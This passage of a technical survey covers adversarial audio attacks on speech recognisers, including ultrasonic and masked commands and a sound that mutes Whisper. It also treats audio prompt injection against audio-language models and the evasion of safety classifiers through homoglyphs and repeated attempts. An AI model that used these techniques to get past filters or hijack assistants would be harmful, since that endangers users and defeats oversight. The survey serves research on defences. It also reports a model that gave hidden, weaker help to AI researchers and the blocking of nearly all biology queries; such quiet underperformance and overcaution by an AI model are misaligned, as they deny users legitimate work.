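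The team divided each recording into short overlapping windows and calculated a masking threshold for every frequency in each window. The threshold combines the masking from all the strong frequencies with the quietest level that people can hear in silence. In place of a norm, the attack uses the penalty

max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

averaged over the frequencies k, where p(k) is the perturbation's level in dB and θ(k) is the threshold. If the threshold at one frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB adds nothing to the penalty and one of 45 dB adds 5.

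Optimising this penalty from the start was difficult, so the attack has two stages. The first finds a small perturbation under the usual L∞ limit. The second drops that limit and pushes the perturbation below the masking threshold. This stage increases the penalty's weight while the attack succeeds and reduces it when the attack fails.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser from Google, and made it output the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. They then recruited 80 people to listen through headphones to unaltered recordings, adversarial examples from this attack, and examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

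| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered | With masking | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged identical to the unaltered recording | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Chose the unaltered recording as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

Listeners are unlikely to notice the change when they hear one recording alone, since the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When they can compare the recording with the original, they do somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

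Simple filters easily remove perturbations that masking hides from human listeners, according to earlier work described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### From simulated rooms to real ones

In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and as echoes from the walls. Qin and colleagues simulated this for rooms of different sizes, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different places. They optimized the examples to work on average across many simulated rooms, as attackers do across viewing angles for printed objects. They tested the attack in 100 simulated rooms they had not used to make the examples.

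Lingvo produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time, depending on how loud the perturbation could be. Without the averaging, none of the masked examples or Carlini and Wagner's examples worked. In the simulated rooms, Lingvo transcribed 31% of unaltered recordings without an error, compared with 59% outside the simulation.

Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%, and the perturbation was no longer hard to hear. Listeners reported noise in 83% of these examples and 6% of the unaltered recordings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the examples did not fully work in real rooms. They describe other attacks from the same period that did work there, but only for phrases of two or three words, and in one case with a perturbation louder than the original sound.

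*ALIF* (2024) describes a later attack that worked through the air on commercial assistants without access to their weights. The paper reports tests of seven commands on Amazon's Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. With the best loudspeaker at 15 centimetres, Echo accepted six of the commands and Cortana accepted all seven. At 2 metres, one assistant accepted one command and the other accepted four. The attack worked well when the signal was at least 20 dB louder than the background noise and became less reliable as the noise got louder.

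### Ultrasonic commands

People cannot hear sound above about 20 kHz, but a microphone can turn it into an electrical signal that a recogniser treats as speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this effect in *DolphinAttack* to send silent commands to voice assistants. Retraining the recogniser would not remove the flaw, which is in the hardware, because the recogniser already transcribes the signal it receives correctly.

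An ideal microphone's output is proportional to its input. Real microphones and amplifiers also add a small amount of the input squared:

output = A·s + B·s².

The attacker uses the command m(t) to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier:

s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft).

All the frequencies in this sound are ultrasonic. But the square of a cosine is ½ plus a cosine at twice the frequency, so the squared term contains

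B·m(t) + ½B·m(t)²,

along with a constant and parts at about twice the carrier frequency. The filter after the microphone removes the ultrasonic parts and leaves the command, slightly distorted by the m(t)² term. For example, a 400 Hz tone on a 25 kHz carrier produces sound at 24.6, 25 and 25.4 kHz. The squared term creates the differences between these frequencies, 400 and 800 Hz, which are both in the audible range.

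A digital filter that removes ultrasound cannot block the command, because the command is already at ordinary speech frequencies by the time the signal becomes digital.

#### Range and background noise

The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which ran seven recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. Its maximum range varied by device from 2 to 175 centimetres. An Amazon Echo responded from 165 centimetres away, while several phones responded only within 10. The differences came mainly from the microphones and circuits, since devices running Siri gave very different results.

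Background noise interfered more with longer commands. In simulated office noise, an Apple Watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "Turn on airplane mode" every time. In street noise, it recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time and "Turn on airplane mode" 30% of the time.

Other equipment extended the range of these attacks. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a 100% success rate on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Early attacks needed special ultrasonic loudspeakers, but *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes a later method, NUIT, that uses frequencies just low enough for ordinary loudspeakers to play.

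#### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the only successful attack woke Siri from 2 centimetres away. A device could also detect the ultrasonic carrier before the filter removes it, recover the command it carries, and subtract that command from the signal.

Software can look for the distortion that the microphone leaves in the recovered command. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly sorted all 14 others. The test was very small, and every recording contained the same phrase in a synthetic voice.

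Existing devices are hard to protect against attacks. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) note in *MetaGuardian* that manufacturers usually build microphones into closed chips, that many smart speakers do not give outside software access to the audio, and that detectors tuned to one microphone often fail on another. Some defences respond to an attack by switching the assistant off, which also stops the owner from using it.

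One proposed defense against ultrasonic attacks is a small 3D-printed attachment that blocks sound between 16 and 40 kHz before it reaches the microphone. It contains hollow chambers that resonate at ultrasonic frequencies and needs no power or software. In controlled tests on nine devices, it stopped three ultrasonic attacks at the distances where earlier studies had found them effective.

The attachment also amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz to disrupt audible adversarial examples, and it stopped five existing attacks of that kind. This protection is less certain, because an attacker who has the attachment could account for the amplification when optimising the audio. Blocking ultrasound is harder to get around, because an ultrasonic attack needs those frequencies to carry its command to the microphone.

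*SUAD* (2025) proposes an active defence that transmits its own ultrasonic signal to disrupt the hidden command. The defender doesn't know when an attack will start or which carrier frequency it will use, so the signal has to work for any timing and frequency.

### Whisper and random noise

OpenAI trained Whisper on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, and it transcribes speech well despite accents, poor recordings and background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is also robust to adversarial examples. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words.

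The table compares random noise as loud as the speech with PGD perturbations 35 dB below it, for the multilingual versions of Whisper.

| Model | Weights | No noise | Random noise, 0 dB | PGD, −35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% |
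| Large | 1.55 billion | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

In every model, an adversarial perturbation with 1.8% of the speech's amplitude caused more errors than random noise at full strength. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, but the largest still got almost half the words wrong under attack.

Olivier and Raj also attacked a recogniser similar in size to Whisper Small but trained on far less speech. Its error rate under PGD was 75.9%, almost the same as Whisper Small's, but random noise raised it to 89.1%. Whisper's much larger training set had made it more robust to random noise but not to this attack.

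In a test with 17 recordings, a targeted attack made the models output a chosen sentence between 53% and 100% of the time. The attack needed louder perturbations for the large multilingual versions than for the English-only ones, averaging up to about 5% of the speech's amplitude.

Multilingual models can also be attacked through language identification, which they perform before transcribing the speech. Perturbations at only −45 dB made Whisper Medium misidentify the language, and its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. A universal perturbation, which can be added to any recording, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

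### Making Whisper stop transcribing

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimised a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output its end-of-transcript token first, so the transcript is empty. The sound is added before the speech, which stays unchanged. The same sound works on almost any recording, making it an audio counterpart of the universal perturbations for images.

The attack used a separately trained sound for each of eight Whisper models, with its amplitude limited to 2% of the largest value a recording can hold. When these sounds were used on new recordings, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcripts were much shorter than usual. The sounds also worked on other speech datasets and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

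A listener would probably hear the attack as a brief burst of static. Someone could use it to hide harmful speech from automatic moderation, or to stop others from transcribing a private conversation.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tests another kind of protective perturbation on phone assistants. It finds that background noise weakens the perturbation as the sound travels farther, but at 20 centimetres the noise also makes the assistant mishear more words, which helps protect the speaker.

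#### Partial suppression

In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) found that the muting sound could be even less noticeable for two of the smaller English models, as it still worked well with a quarter of the amplitude limit and a length of 0.4 seconds.

Wong and Shen also tried a looser goal, rewarding the end token anywhere in the first few positions instead of only at the start. On the smallest model, this raised the share of empty transcripts from 80.4% to 97.9%. On the larger model, it fell from 94.8% to 22.5%, though they report that the optimisation had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs on small samples, so it is not clear that the looser goal is better.

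Neither kind of sound transferred between the two models. A sound made for one caused no empty transcripts on the other.

Wong and Shen then tested simple defences on the smallest model. Mu-law compression, a telephone technique that stores quiet samples more precisely than loud ones, did not weaken the attack. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, worked best with a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kHz. Whisper receives frequencies up to 8 kHz, so this filter removes only the top of the range, where the attack sound apparently had much of its effect. The sound was made without accounting for the filter, and a new one made with the filter in place might use lower frequencies.

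### Defences against attacks made in advance

Newer tests confirm that many defences stop a muting sound made for an unprotected model. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made several kinds of adversarial example for unprotected Whisper Small and tested them on protected versions. The table gives word error rates on English speech. AudioPure, one of the defences, cleans the sound with a generative model before Whisper receives it.

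| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminates the first two attacks, but the attacker had optimised them against the unprotected model, so these figures measure how well the attacks transfer to the retrained one. In Wong and Shen's test, a sound made to mute one Whisper model had no effect on another, so retraining alone might be enough to defeat an old sound. An attacker with the retrained model's weights could still make a new one.

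The feature attack, by Liao and colleagues, got past every defence. It converts the speech into another speech model's internal representation, changes that representation by up to 10%, and generates new sound from the result, rather than adding noise to the recording. Defences designed for small changes to the waveform are poorly suited to it. The same recordings also caused word error rates of 53% on Whisper Large and about 40% on two recognisers with different designs.

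The comparison with PGD is unequal because a small change in the representation can be a large change in the waveform. These defences were trained to handle additive noise, and the feature attack falls outside the perturbation budget they were built for, much as a rotated image falls outside an L∞ budget.

### When the attacker knows about the compression

Compression seems well suited to removing perturbations because it discards details that listeners hardly notice. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared two common formats, MP3 and Opus, with neural codecs. A neural codec replaces each short piece of sound with the closest entries in learned tables called codebooks, and a second network rebuilds the sound from those entries.

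An initial attack on Whisper Base did not account for the compression. It changed the recording by at most 0.1% of its peak amplitude and raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. Random noise within the same limit had no measurable effect.

| Processing before Whisper | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| MP3 | 19.6% |
| Opus | 19.2% |
| DAC, neural | 11.1% |
| EnCodec, neural | 10.5% |
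| Mimi, neural | 8.9% |

More codebooks preserve more detail, including more of the perturbation, but too few damage the speech. An intermediate number seemed to give the best protection.

The next attack took the codec into account but ignored it when computing the gradient, because choosing the closest entry has no useful gradient. Attacks on image defences treat rounding the same way. With five times the budget, word error rates were only about 7% for the three neural codecs, compared with 59% for MP3. However, the attack made little progress on its own loss, which is a sign of gradient masking, so the low error rates may not mean that the neural codecs are secure.

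Prescott and colleagues therefore designed an attack that replaces the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted mixture of entries, which has a usable gradient. Closer entries get more weight, and as the attack continues, the weights concentrate on the closest entry until the mixture behaves almost like the real codec. This attack substantially raised error rates for codecs with few or a medium number of codebooks, and the apparent advantage of a medium number largely disappeared. A stronger attack may exist, because the team used the same settings for every codec.

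Olivier and Raj tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the audio before recognition, on Whisper Base. It cut the word error rate under PGD at −35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

### Language models that take audio directly

Many assistants now use an audio-language model instead of a separate speech recogniser. The model receives the audio directly, along with any written request, and can answer questions about it or carry out tasks. Adversarial audio can therefore change what the model does as well as what it transcribes.

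Chen and colleagues studied attacks in which a user gives the model a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, that someone else has altered. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the team optimised each perturbation over many possible requests. They also shaped it to resemble natural echo, which listeners find less suspicious than added noise.

On 13 open models, the recordings caused the chosen misbehaviour 79% to 96% of the time on average with requests the team had not used in the optimisation. The misbehaviour ranged from ignoring the recording to taking actions the user had not asked for. The attack worked less often when the altered part was a small share of the recording. Changing 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one.

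Adversarial recordings made on open models also worked on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, with success rates from 14% to 98% depending on the agent and the behaviour. The agents were commercial versions or close relatives of the open models, so this is weak evidence about systems with entirely private designs.

An attacker may not need the language model's weights. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked only Qwen2-Audio's encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation. One universal perturbation worked across recordings and speakers and led the language model to give outputs the attackers chose.

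#### Detecting altered recordings

Warning the model about hidden instructions and giving it examples hardly reduced the success of most of Chen and colleagues' attacks. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check mostly missed attacks that made the model refuse a request, because a refusal can look like a normal answer.

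A detector that examined the model's attention worked much better. The altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request, and the detector caught 93% of them, with 98% of its alarms correct. The team then made recordings that changed the model's attention less. The detector caught only 69% of these, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

#### Distance

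Attacks on audio-language models can also work over the air. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested eight models at 1, 2 and 3 metres and found that success fell with distance. Including simulated room echo in the optimisation raised success considerably, but a larger perturbation alone was not enough.

An attacker can also play spoken instructions while the user is talking, without a finely tuned perturbation. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) found that this could work at distances of 2 to 5 metres, although it was generally less effective farther away. Echo interferes less with ordinary speech than with a faint perturbation, but people in the room may also hear the instructions.

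## Why safety classifiers are exposed

A safety classifier is a model that detects harmful content so that it can be blocked or flagged. Phone apps use these classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to catch abusive posts, and AI companies use them to check users' requests to a chat model and its replies. A classifier's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

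Any classifier can have adversarial examples, but a safety classifier also has opponents who benefit when it errs. It must find rare harmful items among many harmless ones, usually with much less computing power than the system it protects. The people it blocks can often see its decisions and try again.

### Senders who adapt

A test set contains messages from people who were not trying to get past the classifier being tested, so a high score predicts future performance only if senders keep writing the same way. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026) measured how much this matters for spam filters. The study's best filter, a version of BERT trained on text messages, detected 98.9% of the spam in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless messages. It also caught 910 of 913 phishing messages from a separate, newer collection. But it caught only 41.3% of 300 spam messages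 after the researchers added homoglyphs (look-alike characters) to them.

In a delivery test, homoglyphs and invisible characters reached phones intact over both SMS and RCS, but direction controls did not, because the messaging app on the sending phone corrupted them. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may treat unusual characters differently.

The table shows the share of spam that each filter detected. The last three rows are defences discussed below.

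| Filter | Unaltered | Added spaces | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three phone apps | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| BERT, trained on all the attack types | 97.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| BERT, trained on two attack types | 99.7% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 79.7% |
| Three unlike filters, any one can flag | 99.7% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 88.6% |

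The other two apps detected about 79% of the unaltered spam but only 40% to 55% of these altered versions. A single added space, which any reader would overlook, lowered detection nearly as much as the hidden characters did.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send many versions of the same message and needs only one to get through. If each version has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that 100 versions all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds about 87% of the time. The attacker has a better than even chance of success after 35 attempts.

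This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but versions of one message share a topic, links and most of their wording, so a classifier that detects one is more likely to detect the others. In the extreme case, a classifier detects 98% of harmful messages however the sender words them, and never detects the other 2%. A hundred attempts at a given message are then no more likely to succeed than one.

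An attacker who learns from each result can also do better than one who guesses independently. The black-box attacks on image classifiers work this way, using each answer to choose the next change. The 87% figure therefore illustrates how a small error rate grows over repeated attempts, and the figure for a real filter could be much lower or higher.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful messages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million messages, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are right.

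For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. An operator can lower the rate by raising the score at which the filter flags a message, but the filter then misses more harmful messages. A higher threshold also helps attackers, since a smaller change can bring a message's score below it.

Spam filters have an easier task because spam is common. Estimates of its share of text messages range from 13% in an older collection to 35% worldwide. After training on altered spam, the BERT filter had a detection rate of 98.66% and a false-alarm rate of 0.82%. At those rates, 86% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of messages were spam, but only 1.2% would be correct if one message in 10,000 were spam.

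*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. Because these weights apply to rates, how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm. The classifier they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

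Anthropic made a different choice for biology when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin". Blocked biology requests go to a less capable model instead of going unanswered, so each false alarm is less disruptive for the user.

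In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It still blocks work that could serve either medicine or weapons, including much professional research in virology and toxicology.

### Detectors of machine-written text

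Sometimes no threshold gives acceptable results. In October 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reported tests of a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. At its default threshold, the detector identified 98.5% of machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. A much stricter threshold removed these false alarms but reduced the detection rate to 1.2%. The detector seemed to respond to formal prose with a varied vocabulary, whether a person or a machine had written it.

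The detector was also vulnerable to homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters. It caught every machine-written text in the test before the attack, 87% when homoglyphs replaced 5% of the letters (about 15 per text), and 59% when they replaced 20%. Replacing letters beyond 20% made no further difference. Changes of wording had much less effect. The detector still caught 95% of the texts after another language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human, and a search for damaging word replacements found nothing useful in 49 of 50 texts.

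Text detectors have been vulnerable to character replacement for years. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) reports that replacing every occurrence of two letters lowered an earlier RoBERTa detector's detection rate from 97.44% to 0.26%. Replacing just 1.5% of the characters lowered it to 13.57%.

The detector labelled these texts human, even though no person writes in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. Wolff and Wolff suggest that it had learned to recognise what is typical of machine text and treated everything else as human. Any filter that learns a pattern of harm and passes whatever does not fit has the same problem. An attacker only has to make a message unlike the harmful examples in the filter's training data, even if the result does not look normal.

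### Smaller filters and different inputs

A filter has to check all the traffic, and Kramár and colleagues note that using a second model of similar ability to do this could double the cost of running a chat service. Companies therefore use smaller models, which may be worse at interpreting an exchange than the model they protect.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier report on Anthropic's filters, found this limit in harmless chemistry questions. The filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms at the same robustness to attack, so the filter's limited knowledge of chemistry seems to explain much of the problem.

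A filter that understands less than the main model can also let harmful requests through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters with requests whose meaning the main model could work out but the filters could not.

A filter's input may also differ from what the downstream person or model receives. For example, a homoglyph looks like an ordinary letter to a person but has a different character code, and a filter and a chat model may receive text that was cleaned differently.

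#### Probes

A probe, a small classifier that takes the activations the main model has already computed as input, avoids this mismatch because it works from the same text as the model. It also needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

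Probes can still fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short requests and tested them on requests hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A simple probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 and the other 99,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.994, almost the same as for a harmless text. One such probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

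Using the highest scores instead of the average solves this problem, but a long harmless text contains many tokens that might score high by chance. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless requests.

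### Public models and visible decisions

An attacker who can download a filter can compute its gradients and test any number of messages in private. Several of the spam filters in the September 2026 study are public models. Keeping the weights private gives only partial protection, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another. The letter replacements that Wolff and Wolff chose using a public detector also worked on GROVER, a different detector. GROVER confidently labelled 19 of 20 texts machine-written before the attack and only 3 after it.

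Even without the weights, an attacker can learn from the filter's decisions. A spammer can send test messages to a phone with the same app and see which ones the filter flags. Hiding the decision would prevent this, but it would also keep honest users from knowing that the filter has affected them.

At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. After protests in June 2026, the company made these restrictions visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that the hidden version could target requests more narrowly and had very few false alarms, but that hiding it had been the wrong choice. It told Fortune (2026) that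 users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

#### Perceptual hashing

Platforms that look for copies of known illegal pictures often use perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 rows and 9 columns and records whether each cell is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 bits. The platform compares this hash with a list of known hashes and reports a match if only a few bits differ.

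Allowing fewer differing bits reduces false matches but makes the hash check easier to evade. If hashes were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in at most 10 of 64 bits about once in 100 million comparisons. With a million hashes on the list, about 1% of harmless pictures would match one of them by chance. Allowing only 5 differing bits would cut that share to less than one in a million, but a smaller alteration could then prevent a match. Real hashes are less evenly spread than random ones, so false matches are probably more common than these figures suggest.

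Anyone who can compute the hash can check in advance whether an altered picture still matches. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs on users' devices with a neural network called NeuralHash. Within two weeks, a developer had rebuilt the network from files already on Apple devices, and others had made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Such collisions could make a system report an innocent picture. Apple's design included a second, different hash on its own servers to catch these collisions. The company later dropped the plan.

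### Training on attacks

Training on altered spam worked well against the alterations it included. The BERT filter's detection rate on messages with homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, while false alarms rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

To test whether this protection extends to new attacks, the researchers trained another copy on only two types of change, inserted letters and invisible characters. It detected other changes to letters, such as swaps and deletions, about as well as the copy trained on everything, but it reached only 79.7% on homoglyphs. Training therefore helped most against attacks similar to those in the training data, as adversarial training does for images.

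The fully trained filter may have learned to treat unusual characters as a sign of spam. It caught more of the spam with homoglyphs (99.5%) than of the unaltered spam (97.9%), and all the altered messages added to its training data were spam. The study measured false alarms only on ordinary harmless messages, and the rate might be higher for harmless messages that mix Russian and English. Adding altered harmless messages to the training data would be a sensible precaution.

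A more direct way to deal with homoglyphs is to replace them with the Latin letters they resemble before the text reaches the detector. This cut the share of texts that evaded the October 2026 detector from 41% to 2%, although it can damage text in other scripts.

### Combining unlike detectors

An adversarial text that fools one model often fails on another that splits text into tokens differently. The spam researchers therefore combined three filters: the BERT copy trained on two attacks, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads words in order) and fastText, a simple, fast classifier. The system treated a message as spam if any filter flagged it, which raised detection of spam with homoglyphs to 88.6%. Detection was 48.6% when at least two filters had to agree and 20.6% when all three did.

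When any one filter can flag a message, the filters' false alarms also add up. The three filters together had a false-alarm rate of 2.94%, and the LSTM alone had 2.90%. If 5% of messages were spam, about 64% of the combined system's alarms would be correct, compared with 86% for the single BERT filter trained on all the attacks. With seven filters instead of three, the false-alarm rate in a similar test rose above 11%. The researchers suggest using larger groups only where losing a legitimate message matters little, as with advertising. Blocking a bank's login code, by contrast, could lock someone out of an account.

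Combining detectors in a cascade reduces false alarms and cost. A cheap classifier checks every input and passes only doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025. The pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Google has deployed probes like these, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded to hide their purpose, while Flash missed 21%.

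### Costs and test results at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues describe three successors and compare them with an updated version of that design. They paid people to attack each system by looking for a single strategy that worked on eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

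| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

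In the last system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This worked better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The refusal rate, which includes any correct refusals, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct, which is still far better than the 1% in the earlier example.

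The savings in computation are large and well measured, but the evidence that the newest system is harder to attack is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests, so the attackers' effort may have differed.

No attack on the last system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. No attack on the third system did so in the paid tests either. However, experts outside that programme later used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find attacks on the third system that worked across the questions. A failed search by one group of attackers is therefore limited evidence about what a more determined group could do.

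### Monitoring accounts and limiting attempts

A service can also limit repeated attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 2% chance per message succeeds 87% of the time in 100 tries. If the service closes an account after ten blocked messages, the chance that a message gets through before then is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An attacker with ten accounts can still make 100 tries and succeed 87% of the time, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

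Mobile operators already use controls of this type. They check for unusual volumes of messages, many similar messages and false sender names, and some apps keep lists of numbers that other users have reported. None of these checks depends on how the filter processes a particular word. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* used a new SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect the results, so a spammer who sends thousands of messages might do worse than the paper's figures for the apps suggest. Content filters are more important for RCS messages, which travel over the internet and bypass the operators' SMS systems.

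Limits on accounts can also harm honest users, because false alarms are not spread evenly. A chemist asking questions as hard as those in GPQA would have triggered Anthropic's 2025 classifier ten times in about 40 questions, while someone who never discusses chemistry may never trigger a filter. Closing accounts automatically would remove the people with the best reasons to ask. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls and later review of usage, and it has begun to offer verified life scientists a less restrictive version of its biology safeguards.
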